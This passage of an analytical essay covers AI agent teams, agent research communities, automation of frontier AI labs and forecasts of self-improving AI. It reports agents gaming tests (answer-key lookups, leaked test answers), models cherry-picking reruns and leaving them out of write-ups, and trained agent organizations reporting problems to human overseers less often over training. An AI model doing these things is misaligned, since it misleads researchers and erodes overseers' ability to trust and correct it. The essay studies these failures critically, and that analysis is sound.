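Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent gets more than 45 percent of a job right. This makes sense, because there is less left to improve and coordination takes as much work as before. If the rule holds, a team that is worth having today may become a waste of money once the next model comes out. But the rule is based on only six kinds of job, and the office tasks don't fit it well. Single agents already scored 63 percent on them, and the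 best kind of team still did slightly better.

They report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of how much extra work the coordination failures caused. The teams' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. A coordinator that checks the work probably helps, but by far less than a factor of four.

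Some scientific work splits up even more easily than financial analysis. In October 2026, 1,946 agents examined the results of switching off disease-related genes in mouse brains and connected them with the scientific literature. The atlas they used covers 1,947 such disruptions, roughly one per agent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). Experts compared 20 of the group's reports with a single agent's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the group's in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10. On the largest workload, the group cited over 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. The experts judged only the reports, and nobody has yet tested whether the biological explanations are right.

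### Practice as a team

None of these teams had practiced together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to work as an organization. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents all run on the same weights and share files and a message board. During training, the researchers rewarded the whole team for its result, without dividing credit among the agents, and set a deadline so that working in parallel would help.

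The trained model scored 39.0 percent as an organization on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent alone. It did better as an organization on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The gains were largest on knowledge work that agents could divide, and organizing didn't help with coding. Two models without this training did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when the researchers organized them the same way. The roles and the message board were therefore not enough by themselves, and the agents had to learn to use them.

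The teams changed how they worked during training. On software projects, team leaders rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. At first most teams split a program into components and gave one to each agent, but later many divided the work into building, testing and reviewing.

Much of the improvement came from thinking more. A single agent that used as many tokens as the organization recovered about four-fifths of the gain, and eight agents that worked separately, with a final step to choose the best answer, reached similar scores. For these tasks, the benefit of organization was largely speed. The researchers estimate that the organization finished about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents.

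### A community of 936 AI scientists

A research community also has to choose its questions, check its members' answers and decide what to believe. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues gave these tasks to AI agents in *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared server, mostly experiments on small language models, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created.

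The agents often admitted their mistakes. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected one of their own claims before publishing it. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. After the laboratories began giving negative and positive results the same credit, other agents cited both equally often. Agents also recalculated each other's headline findings from the saved output, and every finding they checked came out the same.

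These audits could show that a paper reported its output correctly, but not that the experiment had measured the right thing. One laboratory's agents had founded a journal, and the journal's editor once read the code of three submissions while the referees were offline. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program that was supposed to check answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Recalculating the scores from the saved output would only have reproduced the inflated results. The pilots at Melbourne had the same difficulty when they compared two sets of speeds calculated from the same mistyped weight.

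Less than two minutes after the editor warned the others, another agent checked its own submission and found that the answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

The journal's referees, who normally read only the text, were much less useful. They handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. When given 16 drafts with a known flaw, they caught it in 11. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had openly mentioned the limitation, so an objection gave almost no indication of whether the flaw was still there. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion.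 Human reviewers, who seldom have time to rerun an experiment, might not do much better from the text alone.

Agents were worst at interpreting their results. A study that is too small will often find nothing significant even when an effect is real, yet 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported such null results treated them as proof of no effect. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" of a model's ability to improve itself.

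The agents also produced few new ideas. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 human papers on the same subject. Continual learning means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods, and the agents' studies had passed no similar selection.

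A fairer comparison set 202 of the agents' papers against matched human preprints from the same months. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a 10-point scale, and the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigor. However, the judges were two language models that read only the text, and the study had found such judges unreliable. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were about as good as the human ones. If that procedure caused the difference, it improved the papers more than adding hundreds of agents did, but the laboratories may have differed in other ways.

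More communication caused some of the problems that models of human science predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader and stopped exploring, much like the doctors in Zollman's model who gave up on a good drug.

### Grants and peer review in Research City

Large groups of agents can develop leaders and a division of labor without being asked to. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) conclude that designers should deliberately choose how to organize agents, and propose copying the institutions of science. A total of about 10,000 agents have done research in their system, Research City. A few hundred of these are principal investigators, who belong to labs and compete for computing time.

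A person called the mayor controls the budget but doesn't tell anyone what to work on. The mayor publishes a call for proposals with a topic, a sum of money and a time limit. Each investigator who receives the call either writes a proposal or explains in writing why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method could support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bold enough bet. The best proposals get grants, and each winner directs a team of about a hundred agents.

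Some investigators in Research City are mavericks or followers, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations. Others are skeptics, who try to replicate or refute earlier findings. Skeptics apply for the same funding as everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The priority rule gives scientists little reason to repeat someone else's experiment, but a skeptic can win a grant to do so and keeps it even if the result is negative.

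The mayor first asked for better ways to train language models. The labs read the literature and became interested in *growth*, in which developers train a small model and then enlarge it instead of training a large one from the start. How much money growth saves, if anything, depends on whether the cost of the small model is counted. Suppose a large model costs $100 to train from scratch, a small model costs $20 to train, and enlarging the small model and finishing its training costs $60. Growth saves 40 percent if the small model already exists, but only 20 percent if the developer has to train it first.

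One of the first labs noticed this problem. Another lab then won a grant to rebuild the experiment and include the small model's training in the total. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Other labs tested the claim separately and didn't all agree, so the mayor has put out a new call to settle it. The disagreement is a good sign, since agents built on similar models might easily have repeated each other's conclusion. But the city's best-known result may be wrong, and no outside reviewer has checked the papers.

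Asaria and colleagues also haven't compared their city with a simpler arrangement using the same amount of computing. They suspect that a central planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting mattered, whereas the city could fund whoever pointed it out. But a planner could have read the first lab's paper and ordered the same experiment. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than 16 independent agents on the same budget. The city has completed only a few rounds, with around 150 proposals and a few tens of grants.

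### How OpenAI organized the Navier–Stokes effort

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company explains how in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

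OpenAI began on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They divided agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Other groups worked on the remaining Millennium problems and on several easier questions.

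One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours. The researchers hadn't expected this, and decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. They also switched all the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available.

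The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents that received this guidance found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

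The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents shared this equally, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, about three an hour. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, the length of a short book. They therefore did most of their work between messages, unlike the small programming teams that spent whole rounds talking.

People did the sort of work a research director does. They chose the problems, decided which versions to try, noticed that the Euler result was important, moved the agents and decided when the groups should share ideas. The agents produced the mathematics that people passed between groups. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many people were involved. It also doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work or settled disagreements, which would be the most useful thing to know about an organization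 of this size.

Several models of science support keeping groups apart and then pooling their ideas, and the M87 astronomers did something similar. But OpenAI reports no run in which the groups stayed apart, or in which a small team had the same budget. The model also changed halfway through, which makes it even harder to tell how much the groups' organization contributed. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so careful comparisons would be expensive.

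Much smaller groups have also produced major results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how a model at Anthropic used about sixty subagents to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42 percent to more than 66. It wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, roughly one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI agents for about a year, proved a breakdown of the Euler equations with an outside force before OpenAI announced its results. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster has alleged that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their progress, which the company denies. Solving Navier–Stokes in four days may have required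 ten thousand agents, but a smaller group might have solved it more slowly.

### Which organizational problems go away

A group's best size depends on how well its members coordinate, and more skilled members don't necessarily change it. Suppose every agent spends 5 percent of its time coordinating with each teammate. In a group of ten, each agent loses 45 percent of its time, and the group does 5.5 times as much work as one agent alone. An eleventh agent adds nothing, and a twelfth reduces the total. If a better model does twice as much per hour, the best size is still ten or eleven. If agents instead lose only 2.5 percent of their time to each teammate, the best size is about twenty, and the group does 10.5 times as much as one agent. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion with an economic model of firms, and argues that AI agents that developers can copy need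 not face the same frictions as people.

Agents have an advantage here because any member of Zarov and colleagues' organizations could read a teammate's complete working record, which no human manager can do. But reading takes time. If every agent reads a report from every other agent, ten agents have 90 reports to read and a hundred have 9,900. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) lists this burden as one reason that teams of agents scale badly, along with shared work of unknown quality and the failure of individual agents. It proposes that agents coordinate through a shared medium instead of through messages or a leader, and performance with this method kept improving up to 128 agents. The Palau's chart was a similar medium, since the navigator could use a line on it without talking to the sailor who had taken the bearing.

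With AI agents, staffing problems have mostly disappeared. A laboratory moving its physicists to a new problem would have to persuade them and then wait while they learned the subject. OpenAI moved its agents within days and replaced them all with better ones mid-project.

Agents don't need jobs or promotions, which may be why many corrected their own papers so readily. But they can still get credit wrong. In Research City, one agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, treated it as its own earlier work and cited the results. This looks like plagiarism, though the agent may have been confused about whose work it was. Either way, other researchers would think two labs had found the same thing when only one had.

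Agents can also produce more work than people can easily review, a problem that human institutions seldom had to solve. Writing a grant proposal takes a scientist weeks, so funders receive a manageable number. One small call in Research City drew nearly a hundred proposals, and Asaria and colleagues are considering fees and limits for each lab. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in several areas of optimization and physical science, and supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the two researchers expect to need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Somebody still has to decide which of the remaining results are correct, new and worth reading. Agents can do some of this checking, and the 936-agent study suggests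 that they do it much better when they run the code.

AI teams may become less likely to tell outsiders about their problems, as closely knit groups of people sometimes do. Zarov and colleagues tested whether their trained organizations would go along with harmful plans. Almost all the agents refused throughout training, including at least 99 percent of those asked to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of the three scenarios, the agents became less likely to report the problem to a human overseer as training went on. The researchers suspect this happened because the training didn't reward such reports, and they plan to try rewarding them.

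## What automating a frontier AI lab would require

The agents in these communities mostly ran small experiments or worked on questions people had chosen for them. A *frontier AI lab*, a company that develops the most capable AI models, has to choose among very many possible changes to a model, test some of them at great expense, and combine the successful ones in a new model. To automate this, AI would have to do the work of a whole research organization. Sociologists and philosophers studied such organizations for decades before anyone tried to automate one, and found that even the best scientists in a laboratory understand and can check only part of its work.

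### What no one in a laboratory can check alone

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analyzed it. No one person could have lived long enough to do all this or learned all the specialties involved, and some of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, by trusting others who have it, or the knowledge belongs to the group as a whole.

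AI weakens some of Hardwig's reasons, since one model can know many specialties and its copies can do years of reading in a week. But an agent that receives a number from another agent still has to trust it or redo the work, and redoing all the work would cancel the benefit of dividing it.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), compared particle-physics collaborations at CERN with molecular biology laboratories. Biologists usually had their own projects and benches, while the physicists signed their papers as a collaboration. Through constant meetings and status reports, the people working on the detector and the people analyzing its data learned of each other's problems. Knorr Cetina thought the experiment as a whole had replaced the individual scientist as the one who knows. Giere agreed, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* (2002), that such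 a laboratory is a distributed cognitive system, but saw no need to credit it with a mind. Whether or not it has one, AI agents running the experiment would need something like those reports.

A laboratory's equipment also has a history that its users need to know. *Research Laboratories as Evolving Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Nersessian et al., 2003) describes bioengineers who used a device called a flow loop to push liquid over living cells, much as blood flows over the wall of an artery. One researcher had redesigned a bulkier version because of contamination problems. Newcomers who heard this story knew why the loop had its present shape and what they could safely change. Software engineers inherit old code in the same way, and sometimes only one person remembers why an odd-looking line is there.

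Nersessian also studied a laboratory that was trying to get neurons in a dish to learn. The researchers treated sudden bursts of activity across the dish as noise and tried to suppress them. Then a graduate student built a computer model of the dish. Its displays showed patterns in the bursts, and the group began to use them as signals. An agent that had kept minimizing the bursts would have done well on the group's original measure but missed the discovery.

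### One idea's path through an AI lab

Labs keep most of their methods secret, so the path below is simplified and the example idea is invented. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will get better at mathematics if the hardest texts come at the end of its training instead of being mixed in at random.

She first writes a short proposal, drawing on published papers and the lab's records of past experiments. Some of what she needs may be in neither. A colleague might remember that somebody tried a similar ordering two years ago, dropped it because of a software bug, and never wrote it up. Agents can search the records and suggest experiments, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. That share doesn't measure how much the agents contribute to planning, since a good plan may be one sentence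 long and the code to test it thousands of lines.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test of judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with one of its Claude models. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that their judgment is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

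Research managers then decide how much computing power to give the idea. They have a budget and a queue of other requests, and they know which colleagues tend to oversell their ideas. If a test on a small model takes 1,000 chip-hours and a convincing test on a large one takes 100,000, the managers can run a hundred small tests with the computing power needed for one large test. But some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and can change them quickly. In August 2026, security restrictions on the company's Astra models cut the computing power for one type of training on those models by 59 percent within a week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

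Engineers next write the code that reorders the texts. They rely on the lab's shared code, its automatic tests and a rule that somebody must review every change, and they need to know which old components break easily. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its code base. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

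The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, suggests one way to see why. If coding took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could at most double the output of code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the engineer's time. So AI has probably sped up the other work too, or much of the new code is for less important jobs that nobody would have done before.

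The training run may then occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Engineers watch charts of its progress and save copies of the model so they can restart after a failure. Written instructions cover the common problems, but it takes experience to tell whether an odd bump in a curve justifies stopping an expensive run. Agents are already useful for this work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little other guidance. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

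Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This saves time, but the office hours also let the teams' experts hear what other people were trying. Sailors on the Palau caught and learned from mistakes partly because they could overhear each other. An Anthropic employee makes a similar point about small favors between colleagues, calling each question that goes to Claude instead "a lost bid for human collaboration." A lab might recover some of what is lost by letting other people and agents search the records of conversations with AI.

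After the run, evaluators compare the new model with one that saw the texts in random order. They use benchmarks and passages that neither model has trained on, and they need to know how much two identical runs can differ by chance. Agents can run these comparisons and draft the analysis, but they still need help with longer jobs. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

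Finally, research leads decide whether the new ordering goes into the next major model. It may have improved the model's mathematics but made its writing worse, or it may clash with another team's change. Ten changes that have each passed their own tests form 45 pairs that could interfere, and testing every pair at full size would cost too much, so the leads have to guess which combinations are risky. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems, and a government may also have a say in the release.

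### Tests of whole research projects

AI agents have done best when somebody else has set the goal and decided how to measure it. With each model release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

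Anthropic also had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

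#### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a harder test called InnovationEval, in which agents had to produce an idea as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one AI chip running for 3,000 hours. Epoch compared their results with those in a paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. The paper's technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

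On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

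A lab that relied on such write-ups would adopt methods that don't work. Epoch's researchers noticed the problem because they checked the submissions and transcripts themselves. Another agent with access to the full record of runs could perhaps do the same, so the result is stronger evidence that an AI lab needs independent checking than that people must do the checking. The checker would have to differ enough from the agent it checks that it wouldn't excuse the same tricks.

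No model matched the SDPO paper's score, even when Epoch supplied the text. Newer models had probably been trained on the paper already. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. These agents therefore lacked both the ability to think of the idea and some of the skill needed to make it work.

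InnovationEval has so far used only one human paper, which Epoch chose after the paper's method had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same question and 3,000 GPU-hours would also have come up with nothing useful. The results therefore show that these agents can't reliably match a good published innovation, but not how their work compares with what an ordinary researcher produces in a typical month.

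#### Two papers and their shadows

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their paper. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

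The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the humans took. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. The 936 agents in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study often made the same mistake.

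Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers rejected their drafts over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the problems. A human supervisor might have told them on the second day to start again with better data, and a second agent with the authority to do so might also have helped.

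The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers is a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the software around Opus probably wasn't the main cause. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's real tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

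#### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers submitted three manuscripts by its second version for blind review at a workshop of a 2025 AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. This was an early sign that an agent could carry out a small project from beginning to end.

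Kirgis and colleagues think getting a paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because papers cost little to generate, a developer can also submit many and announce only the successes. If ten poor papers each have a 15 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 80 percent.

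Outsiders often can't check such papers properly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38 percent. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a result came from one run or was the best of fifty.

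### How much faster the whole lab becomes

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. This measures how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved, so a fourfold increase in hours need not make progress nearly four times as fast.

Suppose AI makes 90 percent of a lab's work a hundred times faster and doesn't speed up the other 10 percent. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10.9, and people would spend ten of those days on the part AI doesn't do. The lab would be only about nine times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which also limited the small teams of programming agents. If the part left to people shrank to 1 percent of the original work, the project would take about two days, making the lab about 50 times as fast as it was without AI. A forecast of the lab's speed therefore depends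 heavily on how much of the last few percent AI can take over.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People also find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken them without help.

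METR staff later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing, staffing and surveys to see whether AI was speeding up improvement in the models themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and their tentative view that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

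These results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up some of the work but speeding up the whole lab much less. Readers can't check the estimate themselves and, like Hardwig's physicists, have to trust the people who saw the data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

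### Whether people's share of the work will shrink

Anthropic says that people's main remaining advantage is research taste, which includes choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognizing a dead end. It suspects that models may eventually acquire taste, as they have other skills they once lacked. It also says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this.

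The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason to expect people's share to shrink. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Developers can train AI to do well on such measures, and an improvement on one often helps elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed to improve translation and later proved good at generating images.

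Patel also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that much of the work of building advanced AI lies in defining a measure that models can't game and creating the data to go with it. He replies that good measures already exist, and that public datasets have improved mostly through better filtering and better artificial text, which are themselves machine-learning research. A study he helped fund, of datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did.

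He seems right that AI can take over a lot of this work, but a good measure for one stage of training can miss what happens in the next. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the standard score for predicting text doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan still considers the score an excellent research tool. The neuron researchers had a different problem with bursts, because they had to discover that they were trying to reduce the wrong thing.

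Other researchers divide the problem in a similar way. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, describes a conversation in which Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten distinguishes research that optimizes a known goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can state the goal in advance. His example is Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that people will still have to specify what they want from AI even after it does all the technical work. Both still find it credible that AI will make researchers ten times as productive within two years.

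Schulman's point is the better argument that a lab needs human members. A model might learn to pick promising experiments as well as Radford did, so a lab would have no technical reason to leave that choice to a person. But deciding how a model should treat its users depends partly on what people want, and as with Galton's *vox populi*, even a machine's accurate guess isn't the same as their answer. Making that decision might take people very little time, so it could remain a human job without slowing the lab down much.

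### Computing power as a limit

Even a lab whose agents never tire and have good research taste has to run experiments. If it has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month, agents that can write the code for 10,000 won't make its research a hundred times faster. They can help by choosing the best hundred or by reducing the compute each experiment needs. The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test shows how large that reduction can be for a small program, but a lab's main training code has probably had most of its obvious waste removed already.

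People who study AI progress disagree widely about how much it would speed up if researchers worked faster with the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It quotes Anthropic as saying that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed gain was fourfold.

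A simple formula shows how much this matters. If progress $P$ grows as a power of the speed of research labor $L$, with computing power fixed, then

$$P = L^{a}$$

Redwood's guess gives an $a$ of about 0.43, because $5^{0.43}$ is about 2, while Anthropic's figure gives about 0.19. If agents made research labor a hundred times faster, progress would speed up by a factor of about 7 using Redwood's guess and 2.4 using Anthropic's figure. Nobody knows whether the relationship keeps this form over such a large range.

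Kaplan writes that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concludes that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

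These views are compatible, because the final training run uses only a small part of a lab's computing. A chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need about 70 million hours for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that money goes to serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

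We can't infer from past progress in algorithms how fast AI would improve on a fixed number of chips, because labs made that progress while their computing power was growing very quickly. Anthropic, for example, spent only $433 million on computing in all of 2023. OpenAI reports that its researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than ever before, but notes that it also had far more computing power than in 2025.

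### Forecasts

A *software-only singularity* is an intelligence explosion that needs no additional chips, and it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of one within three years at 10 to 20 percent, because he thinks there is too little evidence for such a powerful feedback loop. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. In their debate, published by Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo also says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

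Several people close to the labs expect large changes sooner than Erdil does. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Christiano, a researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, says in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

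People who work at a lab know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to believe in its plans. Clark and Erdil are forecasting different events, too. Clark could be right that a model will train its successor by itself, and Erdil could be right that progress still won't explode, if each new model has to wait for chips to run the experiments.

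## Why acting in the world takes standing and access as well as ability

A lab that needs more chips has to order them from a supplier, who wants a signature from somebody who can legally commit the company. An AI agent might negotiate a better price than the purchasing manager and still be unable to sign for the order. Making the agent smarter doesn't remove this obstacle, because the authority to sign depends on how other people treat the agent.

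### What makes a signature count

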